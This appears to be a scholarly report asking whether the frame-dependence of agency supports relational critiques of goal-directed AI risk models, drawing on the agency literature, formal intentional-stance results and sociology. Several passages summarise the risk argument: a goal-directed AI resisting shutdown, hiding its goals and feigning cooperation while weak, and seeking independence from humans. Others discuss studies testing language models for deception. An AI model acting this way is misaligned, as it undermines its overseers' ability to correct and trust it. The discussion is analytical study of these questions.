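# Does the frame-dependence of agency support relational critiques of goal-directed AI risk models?

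## Goals, agents and frames in arguments about AI risk

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals, and agency is the capacity to do this. Chess programs and self-driving taxis are agents in this sense, but a program that only labels photographs usually is not. Philosophers tend to require more, such as subjectivity or moral responsibility. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a tension between the two usages and describes agency as a plural concept that varies with context.

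Many of the gravest warnings in AI safety concern agents, because a capable system with the wrong goal could end up working against the people who built it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system is an agent can be judged only relative to a reference frame. A frame is a set of choices about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables describe it, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. If the verdict can change with the frame, warnings about AI systems with goals may seem to depend on how we choose to describe those systems. Critics who draw on sociology and anthropology already hold that agency lies between people and machines rather than inside the machine. The paper seems to offer them unexpected support, and this report examines whether it does.

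### How a goal-directed risk model works

People build agents so that they don't have to specify every step. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn of the wheel. Instead, the passenger names the destination and the car works out how to get there. The standard argument about AI risk starts from the fact that this freedom to choose the means also reduces human control.

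A goal-directed risk model is an argument, or a formal model, that derives danger from an AI system competently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full version of the argument, which does not depend on malice. It starts with a goal that has gone wrong in one of two ways. Developers may specify the goal badly, so that a system can satisfy the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, much as people exploit loopholes in a law. Training may also instil a goal that matches the intended one during training and testing but departs from it in use.

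Whatever a system's final goal, it will usually do better with more resources, more control over its surroundings and continued operation. Writers on AI risk call these instrumental goals, and they expect systems with very different final goals to converge on them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) illustrates this with a system that manages a company's supply chain. Backup suppliers give it more options when deliveries fail, and its own computers let it respond faster. A shutdown in a busy period would stop it from doing its job, so resisting shutdown is also an effective strategy. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers, and the seekers learned to get past the barriers with ramps. Both learned to control objects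 because it helped them win. This is decent evidence for the general mechanism, but the designers supplied the blocks, and using them in a game is very different from resisting human operators.

A system pursuing a goal will come into conflict with people if they stand in its way, which they can do by switching it off, retraining it or taking its resources. Bengio and colleagues reason that a system with a strong goal of preserving itself would look for ways to prevent this, and that the surest way would be to end its dependence on humans. While it was weaker than humans, it would do better to hide its goal and appear cooperative. A bargain between the two sides might hold for a time, but only while neither could be confident of winning, so the danger grows as the system becomes more capable.

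The argument is open to dispute at every step and does not show how likely the outcome is. A falling rock can also kill people, but a wall can stop it. The model predicts that a capable system with the wrong goal will get around the wall, or find another route to the same end, in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. Without goal-directedness, that prediction has no support.

### Two definitions of goal-directedness

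From here on, goal-directedness means how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it steers outcomes toward a goal. Definitions in the risk literature differ slightly.

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, does not qualify if it learns only to assign accurate probabilities, but it does if its designers make it weight one category twice as heavily as another. A language model that has learned only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no goal in this sense, though further training on instructions and human ratings typically gives it one. Even without that training, a user can get goal-directed behaviour by writing a goal into the input and feeding the results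 of each action back in. The model is unchanged in this last case, so whether a goal-directed system is present depends on whether one counts the model alone or the model together with the software and text around it. The choice of boundary therefore already matters within a leading statement of the risk argument.

Bengio and colleagues' argument depends heavily on this definition. They hold that an AI system poses the dangers they describe only if it combines goal-directedness with intelligence and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Removing any one of these, on their account, removes most of the risk of losing control. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They would also restrict its affordances for safety, but the plan makes little sense unless systems that have goals really differ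 from systems that lack them.

Grey and Segerie prefer to define agency by observable behaviour alone. A system has agency when it consistently steers outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles. The chess program shows agency because it heads for checkmate whatever its opponent does, and we can say this without assuming that it wants to win. They regard agency as dangerous only in combination with other capabilities, such as deception or the ability to tell a test from real use.

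This rebuts the common objection that machines cannot have dangerous desires because they have no desires at all. But an observer still has to say which outcomes count as the target and which changes in circumstances count as obstacles. A system can also meet one definition without clearly meeting the other. The lopsided classifier has a preference, so it meets the first, but it is hard to name any obstacle that it overcomes, as the second requires.

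### Relational accounts and the intentional stance

Relational accounts reject the assumption behind both definitions, that goal-directedness or agency belongs to the AI system. They hold that agency arises in interactions and attributions between parties. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that whether something is an agent is settled in social life, where people hold one another to account, and that the answer can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. They also draw on the idea of distributed agency, in which several people, machines or institutions jointly produce an action. Control and the duty to answer for an accident are spread differently when a person walks, drives a car, or sits behind the wheel of a "self-driving" car that an outside company designed and built. Timaite and Castelle suspect that talk of increasingly agentic AI suits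 companies, which can shift blame onto their products. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, makes a related argument from political science and philosophy, that where ethically significant behaviour is at issue, people should view AI as the outcome of political processes and not as an agent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett brought in the observer differently, through the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this with the physical stance, in which one predicts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which one assumes that it will work as its designer meant, as people do with an alarm clock. To take the intentional stance, one works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose,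 and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it desires. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the full sense. A lectern does not qualify, because saying that it desires to stay where it is predicts nothing that one did not already know.

Dennett argues that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or decline it, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". He therefore rejects the view that beliefs and goals exist only in the mind of the observer. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without ever treating the broker as someone who wants to buy shares. They would still miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

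### Why observers disagree about a thermostat

The thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and switches a boiler on or off, is the stock example in these debates because its workings are well understood. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls it the classic example of a simple agent. It has a minimal model of the world, in which turning the switch on makes the room warmer, and a sensor and a switch that connect it to that world. By the same test, a large language model on its own lacks agency because it has no such connection until someone supplies one.

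Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, takes the opposite view. He thinks it is legitimate to attribute wants and thoughts only when doing so unites episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common, a requirement he calls the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A rule linking one stimulus to one movement covers everything it does, so a desire for food would explain nothing more. If another animal responds to many different cues with many different movements, and the only description that fits all the episodes is that each was likely to bring it food, then it is legitimate to say the animal wants food. A thermostat fails the condition for the same reason as the sea creature. Bennett adds that being an artefact is irrelevant, so a machine with sufficiently varied behaviour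 could meet the condition.

Dennett's position is somewhere between them. He counts the thermostat as a degenerate case and calls the intentional description a handy crutch for people who are not engineers. He also points out that the thermostat's goal is only loosely attached to it, since the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices. Chai and Railton would rather not demand a yes or no answer. They treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these, but they think a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor gets dusty has some claim to be an agent.

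These writers disagree about what a thing must do to count as an agent, not about how a thermostat works, so more facts about thermostats would not settle the dispute. Still, once someone fixes a standard, others can check whether a thing meets it, and there can be reasons for adopting that standard. Bennett's reason is that descriptions which meet his condition allow predictions of the form "it will go after that rabbit somehow", which is the kind of prediction goal-directed risk models need.

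### Two readings and three claims

There are two main ways to interpret the finding that agency depends on a frame. On the relational reading, the choice of frame is arbitrary, so the claim that an AI system has goals reflects the speaker's choices and no fact about the system. Agency then belongs to the social relations and networks in which people attribute it, and risk models that treat AI systems as goal-directed start from a mistake.

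On the objective reading, agency depends on a frame much as velocity and energy do in physics, where a measurement relative to a stated frame is still a fact. On this reading, goal-directedness is objective enough for reasoning about safety, as long as people state their frame and have good grounds for using it.

Much of the argument between these readings conflates three claims that need not all be true together. The first is that agency is frame-dependent, meaning that whether a system counts as an agent can differ from one reference frame to another. The second is that the choice of frame is arbitrary, meaning that no fact about the system and no purpose of the inquiry favours the chosen frame over its rivals. The third is that agency is relational, meaning that it arises between parties.

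Everyday cases show that none of these implies the others. Whether a river is in flood depends on what water level one counts as a flood. But engineers do not pick that level at random, since they know where the houses stand, and a flood is not a relation between parties who hold one another to account. A debt is entirely relational, because it exists only between a debtor and a creditor, but competent accountants will usually agree on the amount.

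The wording of the sources makes the claims easy to confuse. Abel and colleagues write in some places that a system admits several "plausible" boundaries, and in others that the commitments in a frame are "arbitrary". The second claim is much stronger, since several options can be plausible while one is better than the rest. They also leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, as a possible principle. If that principle worked, there would be a reason to choose one frame over another, and the choice would not be arbitrary in the sense above. Timaite and Castelle's claim that agency can vary with the observer also resembles frame-dependence, but their observer is a participant in social life who can praise, blame or demand an explanation. A reference frame is a set of stipulations that a researcher could write down alone.

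Anyone arguing from frame-dependence to a relational critique of risk models therefore has to show that nothing favours one frame over another, and then that social attribution settles whether a system is an agent. Defenders of the models need to show that the frames worth using give similar enough results for the systems that might be dangerous.

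## Why agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues ask what an observer has to decide before applying a definition of agency. Their definition, which comes largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, says a system must meet all four of its conditions to be an agent. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms that regulate its dealings with its surroundings, and adapt what it does in light of those goals.

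Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition requires one of the four choices that make up a reference frame. They do not insist on this definition, since they expect other definitions to require similar choices. The thermostat is again a useful test. Suppose it is a box on the wall that switches the boiler on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warmer.

### Where the thermostat ends

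The obvious boundary for a thermostat is its box. The input is then the temperature of the room, and the output is a signal to the boiler. If we count the boiler as part of the system, the output is heat. If we also count the room, the temperature is inside the system, and the system no longer keeps anything outside itself at 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues borrow a similar case from the physicist Niels Bohr, who observed that a stick can count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing.

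Their main technical evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns to play a video game and shrinks each screen image before using it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program behaves the same way in both cases. But the optimal policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions that would earn the most reward, can change, because a policy can use the full image in the first case and only the shrunken one in the second.

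One of Jiang's examples amounts to a game that ends in one of two states, A or B, where the player wins by choosing the action that matches the state. Earlier moves affect how likely state A is. A player who cannot see the state should use those moves to make A more likely, then choose the action for A. If we move the boundary so that the player can see the state, the player always wins, and the earlier moves do not matter. An optimal policy for the sighted player may therefore make those moves at random, and a learner who cannot see the state would gain nothing by copying that policy.

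The choice of boundary can also change the performance that theory guarantees for a learner, even when the learner and the data stay the same. Jiang imagines two equally likely situations, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a learner that always predicts 0.5. If the boundary hides the difference between the situations, the prediction is correct, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the boundary reveals the difference, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and the guarantee falls to −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below zero.

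Other quantities stay the same wherever the boundary lies. For example, anyone can measure the average reward that a fixed policy earns by running it many times, without deciding where the player ends. Jiang also analyses a standard learning algorithm so that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees depend on the boundary. Similarly, a household's gas bill is the same whether or not we count the sensor as part of the thermostat. But we can't say whether the thermostat controls the boiler as well as it could until we have settled what information it has, and that requires a boundary.

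Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for this dependence, but that proposition is about whether data can verify a common theoretical assumption. Jiang's list of boundary-dependent quantities and the example of the two hidden states provide the support they need. A more serious difficulty is that moving the boundary may only change which system is being described, since the box is one system and the box plus the boiler is another. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary condition might differ from the others in this way, and they do not rely on it alone.

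### What starts the action

A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. To draw this distinction in general, we have to trace actions back to their causes, and Abel and colleagues argue that the result depends on which causal variables we include. They rely on *Discovering Agents*, in which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that when a model leaves out a real decision, whatever that decision directly influences is labeled a decision instead.

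Suppose the occupant of the house sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. In a model that includes this choice, the occupant makes the decision and the thermostat switches the boiler as a result. In a model that leaves the occupant out, switching the boiler becomes the decision, and the thermostat looks like the source of its own action. Both models are accurate about what they include.

### Which goals count

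We can describe anything that produces outputs as if it were pursuing a goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock might have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. We could even say that a broken thermostat that always gives a 20-degree setting has the goal of giving that setting.

The mathematical version of this point comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that might explain a system's behaviour. Abel and colleagues trace it to Russell in 1998 and to Ng and Russell in 2000, who noted that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. If every outcome earns zero, no behaviour earns more than any other, so every behaviour is optimal. Behaviour alone therefore cannot identify a system's goal, or even rule out that the system is indifferent to everything.

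Researchers use an added principle to choose among the possible rewards. Some prefer the simplest explanation. A standard method uses maximum entropy, which roughly means assuming as little as possible beyond what the data show. Dennett suggested asking how useful it is to think of the system as having a goal. Abel and colleagues count any such principle as part of the frame, because the observer has to supply it.

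Whether the thermostat has a goal depends on which principle we adopt. If a goal counts whenever the behaviour fits it, both the working thermostat and the broken one have a goal, but neither does if a goal has to meet Bennett's unity condition.

### What counts as adapting

A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it always follows the same rule. It therefore adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

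A theorem in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) supports this claim. The paper defines an agent broadly, as any rule that takes the history of actions and observations so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. It calls any collection of such rules a basis. An agent searches a basis if, at every moment, it does what some rule in the basis would do, though the matching rule may change over time. The paper proves that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that the agent searches but does not belong to.

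Whether the thermostat adapts depends on the choice of basis, even when its behaviour is the same. If the basis has two rules, "always on" and "always off", the thermostat switches between them for as long as the room keeps warming and cooling, so relative to this basis it never stops adapting. If the basis contains only the thermostat's own rule, the thermostat matches that rule from the beginning and does not adapt at all, because it has no other rule to switch to.

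For a neural network, the natural basis is the set of all possible values of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network moves through this set during training and stops when the weights are frozen. If the basis is instead a set of much simpler rules, the frozen network may keep switching between them indefinitely.

The theorem is so permissive that it covers even a thermostat that is stuck on and ignores the room. One rule might turn the boiler on at even-numbered seconds and off at odd-numbered ones, while another does the reverse. A device that is always on matches the first rule at even seconds and the second at odd seconds, so it "switches" rules every second. Few people would call this adaptation, but the theorem does not exclude it.

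An agent has to meet all four conditions, so changing one choice can be enough to change whether a system counts as one. The working thermostat is an agent if we draw the boundary around the box, leave the occupant out of the model, accept any goal that fits the behaviour and count any change in output as adapting. If we keep the first three choices but count only changes in the rule as adapting, the same thermostat, unchanged, is not an agent.

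### A formal version of the intentional stance

Abel and colleagues base their case on several earlier results, some by members of the same team. The nearest thing to a single theorem is in McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which concerns the third condition, having a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist wants to know whether the robot's behaviour is consistent with doing the best it can to achieve some goal. Like Dennett, they treat this way of describing the robot as optional.

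They describe the robot by its policy, which is the probability of each output at every step, given everything the robot has received and done so far. The policy covers only outward behaviour, not the mechanism inside. They assume that the theorist knows the whole policy, including how the robot would respond to inputs it never receives, which is more than anyone could learn just by watching.

The theorist then invents an imaginary world, called a teleo-environment, that receives the system's outputs and sends back inputs. At each step it also produces a signal, which the system cannot see, that marks either success or nothing. The imaginary world represents the beliefs the theorist attributes to the system, and the success signal represents its goal. The imaginary world need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

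McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give the exact definitions and the proofs. Write P(π, ε) for the probability that a system with policy π achieves success at least once in teleo-environment ε. The policy π is optimal for ε if

P(π′, ε) ≤ P(π, ε) for every policy π′.

When this holds, the theorist can consistently say that the system acts as an ideally rational agent would if it had the beliefs and the goal that ε represents. For the thermostat, ε might be a room in which the thermostat has some chance of succeeding each minute, as long as the temperature has always stayed within a degree of 20. If the thermostat can keep the imaginary room within this range, it is certain to succeed eventually, so its policy is optimal.

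They first show that every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. The simplest example uses a teleo-environment they call "doom", in which success never occurs. Every policy there has a success probability of zero, so all policies are optimal, just as they are with the zero reward.

A stricter condition might exclude such empty interpretations. McGregor and colleagues say that a teleo-environment specifies a policy if that policy is the only optimal one. Doom specifies no policy when the system has more than one possible action, because all policies are then equally good. Their second result is that some teleo-environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same output.

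The proof that random policies fail shows that such a policy is never the only optimal one. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, just as tossing a coin to decide between tea and coffee is a mixture of choosing tea and choosing coffee. Its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. An average cannot be higher than all the numbers that go into it, so at least one of the other policies does at least as well as the mixture.

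The proof that every deterministic policy passes uses a teleo-environment built to test for that policy. The environment sends random inputs and gives a three-in-four chance of success at each step, as long as the system does what the policy would do. After the first departure, the environment turns into doom, where success is impossible. A system that never departs eventually succeeds with probability one, since the chance of having had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ. Any other policy has some chance of departing before it succeeds, so its probability of success is below one. For example, a system that makes a wrong move at the first step has only that step's three-in-four chance of success.

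This construction works for the thermostat, the jammed thermostat and any other deterministic device. In effect, it attributes to the device the belief that doing anything else would end all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour in this way would rarely if ever be useful. They still describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it undermines the hope that an observer could recognise agents by some special way they behave. That hope motivates methods such as the Bayesian one of Orseau, McGill and Legg.

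### Why uniqueness runs in only one direction

Many different teleo-environments specify the same policy, so the second result does not mean that every deterministic system has one true goal. If we know a teleo-environment that specifies a policy, we can work out what the system will do, because only one policy is optimal, but we cannot work back from the policy to a single teleo-environment.

The test environment already gives infinitely many examples, since the chance of success could be anything strictly between zero and one instead of three in four. McGregor and colleagues describe a more deeply different example, an environment that tests for one policy until success occurs and then tests for a completely different policy. Only one success is needed, so the later test doesn't affect which policy is optimal. But the theorist who uses this environment attributes a quite different world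 to the system, and quite different behavior is rewarded there.

In decision theory, the corresponding theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility scale. The scales that fit the same preferences are related in fairly simple ways, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. McGregor and colleagues find no such relation among the teleo-environments that specify one policy. This weakens any comparison with frames in physics, where there are rules for converting measurements from one frame to another.

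A theorist who has attributed beliefs and a goal to a system can, however, always carry that attribution forward consistently over time. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment now, then after another exchange of inputs and outputs it is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, except that it also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. One success is enough, so what the system does next matters only if it has not succeeded already. But other attributions will usually fit the later behaviour equally well.

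The second result also depends on comparing a policy with every other possible policy. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle to show what can happen when the comparison is narrower. The driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and the driver has no memory. Always continuing fails, and so does always turning off. The only optimal policy among drivers without memory is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The observer must therefore also choose which policies to compare, and that choice can change which systems a goal specifies.

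Even whether a system is deterministic can depend on where we draw its boundary. A program that uses random numbers behaves randomly if we count the generator as part of it, but is deterministic if we treat the numbers as inputs. Jiang describes an extreme version for environments, in which we treat the outcomes of all future chance events as part of the starting state, so everything afterwards is deterministic.

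### How much of the argument is proved

The no-go theorem rules out less than its name suggests. McGregor and colleagues assume a boundary by fixing the system's inputs and outputs in advance. They also ignore the internal mechanism, so their result does not exclude a test of agency that looks inside the system. Dennett held that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, but they acknowledge that their framework only determines which interpretations are consistent and cannot rank them. The theorem rules out defining an agent as any system whose behaviour is optimal for some goal. An observer who compares interpretations by how simple or useful they are may still be able to separate agents from other things.

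Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a reference frame mathematically, prove that agency depends on one, or settle on a principle for choosing one, though they suspect the field already has the materials for the definition and the proof.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" concludes that the agency of any system is relative to a frame, but two of its premises cover only some systems. On the source of action, it claims only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers in some cases. On adaptation, it claims that the verdict can differ for many systems. The paper makes a good case that an observer always needs a frame to reach a verdict, but it does not follow that plausible frames give different verdicts about every system. For example, a healthy human adult might count as an agent in all of them.

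The four choices may not all be parts of a frame, either. Choosing a boundary or a set of variables is a way of describing the thermostat, somewhat like choosing coordinates. Deciding what counts as a meaningful goal, or as adaptation, is closer to deciding what the word "agent" means. Abel and colleagues expect agency to remain frame-dependent however the debate about its definition is resolved. This is convincing for boundaries and variables, because even a perfectly precise definition would have to be applied to some system under some description. It is less convincing for goals and adaptation, because everyone who accepted a sufficiently precise definition would have no choice left to make about them.

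### Definitions that state their frame

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a later paper, defines an agent relative to the observer's choices. A modeller must first state what counts as outside the system and which of its large-scale features to treat as objects. The modeller also sets one time limit for an action to make a difference and another for an object to hold together, and chooses a policy for maintaining the object. Something is then an agent if it can stay within stated safety limits, holds together as an object for long enough, and can act to make a difference outside itself in the time allowed. The paper argues that this does not make agency an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices are part of specifying the level of description. Comparisons between systems are valid when the choices match.

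The thermostat shows why the time limits matter. Switching the boiler on or off clearly changes the room's temperature over an hour but barely changes it over one second. A modeller who considered only room temperature over one second would therefore find no agent. Two modellers who state their time limits can at least see why they disagree.

*A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) also makes timescales explicit, but in a theory of biological agency, and describes the criteria for agency as unsettled. The theory separates several conditions that Abel and colleagues combine. Autonomy requires a system to regenerate the structures that hold it together, goal-directedness is maintenance that favours the system's own survival, and agency requires the system to anticipate events and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. A thermostat keeps a room warm but does nothing to keep itself in working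 order, so it seems to lack both autonomy and goal-directedness at any timescale. Stating the timescale does not resolve this disagreement with more permissive definitions, because the disagreement is about whether a goal has to serve the system that pursues it.

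## The case that frame-dependence supports relational accounts

The definitions considered so far differ over what a system must do to be an agent, but they all define agency as a property of the system. Timaite and Castelle instead hold that social life determines what counts as an agent. If they are right, a chatbot can be an agent for one person and not for another, so it makes no sense to ask how much agency a language model has, or to warn that the amount is growing.

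They take the point about amounts from the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who argued in 2001 that nobody can measure agency as a quantity and that researchers should study how particular societies shape it. Anthropologists have plenty of evidence that societies do shape it. Vorhölter's *Agency* (2024) describes political assemblies in Samoa whose members discuss what a person in a given role should do, and usually avoid guessing at that person's motives. People within one society also attribute agency differently on different occasions. Americans often talk as if individuals controlled their own fate, but those who commented publicly on the Columbine school shooting of 1999 almost never held the two shooters wholly responsible. They blamed the parents, the school, gun culture, the media or mental health.

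Machines, too, can seem like agents to some people and not to others, as ChatGPT did in an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff that Timaite and Castelle cite. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people may attribute intentions to a machine because of their own habits of interpretation and not because of anything the machine can do.

Defenders of the relational view have to show that agency is like a debt or a marriage, which exists only because people treat one another in certain ways. Showing that people attribute agency differently is not enough, since people also disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous, and a mushroom's toxicity doesn't depend on what they think.

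### Agency as a licence

Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, offer a theory of that kind. They describe agency as a social status, a licence to act that other people grant and then monitor. They separate agents from non-agents by the abilities others attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. Power matters because "not all entities can grant agency", a line that Timaite and Castelle quote. For example, a court's ruling on who is responsible for a delivery robot affects the robot's status more than a child's belief that it is naughty.

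A driving licence shows why relational accounts are attractive. Whether someone holds one depends on what an authority has done, and examining the driver's brain would not reveal it. The example also shows a limit of these accounts, because an unlicensed driver can still drive and injure people.

Suchman and Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, had already made a related argument about weapons that choose targets and fire without a human decision. The US Department of Defense described research as advancing toward such weapons. Suchman and Weber instead see them as the effect of "particular world-making practices" in which people can intervene. They argue that autonomy is an effect of how people talk about machines and work with them, rather than a capacity built into an entity. These ways of talking and working join humans to machines in some places and separate them in others.

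On this account, engineers and commanders produce a drone's autonomy by dividing up the work so that nobody is watching when it fires, and then describing the shot as the drone's decision. It matters whether people accept that description, because killing in war is lawful only if someone can tell combatants from civilians, and opponents of these weapons insist that a human must be responsible for the killing. In a separate essay, Suchman suggests why people might accept it. Interactions with machines need human labour to succeed, and when that labour is out of sight, "humans disappear and artifacts are mystified".

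Not all writers who speak of distributed agency go this far. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) also finds agency distributed between soldiers and machines, but it places the possible arrangements on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. This treats agency as a quantity, which Ahearn warned against.

### What AI researchers left out of their definitions

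Timaite and Castelle support their case with a close reading of how AI researchers have defined agents since the 1990s. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and examined the most cited works. They then traced citations back to the definitions those works relied on and forward to later works that took them up, and chose a small number of definitions as exemplary. The method is suited to studying what researchers assume when they write about agents, but a hand-picked set can't show how common an assumption is.

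To compare the definitions, Timaite and Castelle adapted a framework from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions. Flexibility is the capacity to determine behaviour and its outcomes, and accountability is how other people interpret and respond to that behaviour. Each dimension has three elements. Timaite and Castelle also recorded whether a definition places agency in an individual or spreads it across several parties. The table illustrates the elements with a taxi driver and lists the scores they gave to six definitions published between 1993 and 1997.

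| Element | Meaning | In a taxi driver | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (flexibility) | Determining whether a behaviour occurs | Turns the wheel | 6 of 6 |
| Composition (flexibility) | Designing behaviour to accomplish something | Plans a route | 6 of 6 |
| Anticipation (flexibility) | Foreseeing how others will react | Expects complaints about a detour | 1 of 6 |
| Evaluation (accountability) | Facing praise, blame and demands for reasons | Has to explain a missed flight | 0 of 6 |
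| Entitlement (accountability) | Having a right to act in a certain way | Holds a permit to carry passengers | 0 of 6 |
| Obligation (accountability) | Having a duty to act in a certain way | Owes the passenger the journey | 1 of 6 |

Five of the six definitions have identical scores. They place agency in an individual, require control and composition, and leave out everything else. The exception comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many interacting agents and called autonomy "an intrinsically social notion". In his account, an agent that has benefited from another's action may have to return the favour.

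The grid is convincing evidence that these researchers left accountability out. Timaite and Castelle go further, saying that the resulting notion of agency is incoherent if relational accountability is fundamental to agency. A roboticist who wanted a word for machines that cope with changing surroundings could reply that the word was never meant to cover blame. The scoring also involves some judgement. For instance, Wooldridge and Jennings listed "social ability" among the marks of an agent in 1995 but received no credit for anticipation or for any form of accountability.

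Their evidence that the researchers themselves disagree is harder to dismiss. The roboticist Tim Smithers held that an autonomous system had to steer itself in ways an observer could not predict. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig required only that it direct its actions toward a goal, and it did not much matter who had set the goal.

Some of these writers had already noticed the observer's role. Introducing the field in 1997, Jeffrey Bradshaw contrasted a descriptive approach, which lists an agent's attributes, with an ascriptive one, in which the same agent may seem intelligent to one person and dumb to another. He reported that many researchers found the descriptive approach more acceptable. In the same year, Franklin and Graesser held that a program is an agent only with respect to some environment. Both ideas resemble frame-dependence, but neither involves praise, blame or duty.

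### The charge against research on deception

Timaite and Castelle direct their sharpest criticism at safety researchers who test whether language models deceive people. One example is a 2024 study by Hagendorff, which reported deceptive behaviour in recent models such as GPT-4. The prompts told the model that it wanted to achieve something that would involve deceiving someone. Hagendorff could amplify the effect by having the model write out its reasoning first.

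Timaite and Castelle draw on an objection by Summerfield and colleagues that such research assumes that the written reasoning reflects an inner process, that a model can know someone is testing it, and that it can intend to confuse people. Restating this in terms of their grid, they argue that a researcher who tells a model what it wants has already credited it with foresight about other people's reactions, a duty to follow instructions, and a right to carry them out and defend them afterwards, so it is no surprise when the researcher then finds an agent. They compare the procedure to divination among the Azande of Central Africa, whose witch-doctors use mechanical tests to discover the hidden intention behind an event. They add that, by their own relational standard, language models really are agents, but only for the researchers who treat them as such.

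*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concedes part of this in explaining why it is hard to attribute goals to a language model. We can usually guess whether an animal wants food, a mate or an escape, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody is sure what drives, if any, a language model has. In ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are its words, so when it contradicts itself, we may have no way to tell which statement, if either, it believes.

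But an assumption that makes an experiment possible does not guarantee its result. A model told to want to win at chess may still lose, and a model told to deceive someone may fail. The prompt does supply the goal, so the experiment can show that a model is able to pursue a deceptive goal it is given, but not that it would adopt one unasked. The charge has much less force against a test in which nobody supplies a deceptive goal. The charge also depends on the fuller notion of an agent. We can test whether assuming that a system has a goal predicts its behaviour without granting that it has duties or rights.

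### Why not actor-network theory?

Actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop, might seem to fit frame-dependence more naturally. It counts as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens, and Latour's examples include a hammer, a basket, a door closer and a cat. On this view, agency always belongs to a network, and things can have it without intending anything, so nobody has to settle whether an AI system has intentions. *Reassembling Agency* (2025) draws on the theory to study AI in science. It uses the word "agencing" for what scientists do when they debate and arrange which parts of the work belong to people and which to machines. Seen this way, AI looks more like a continuation of old scientific practices than a break with them.

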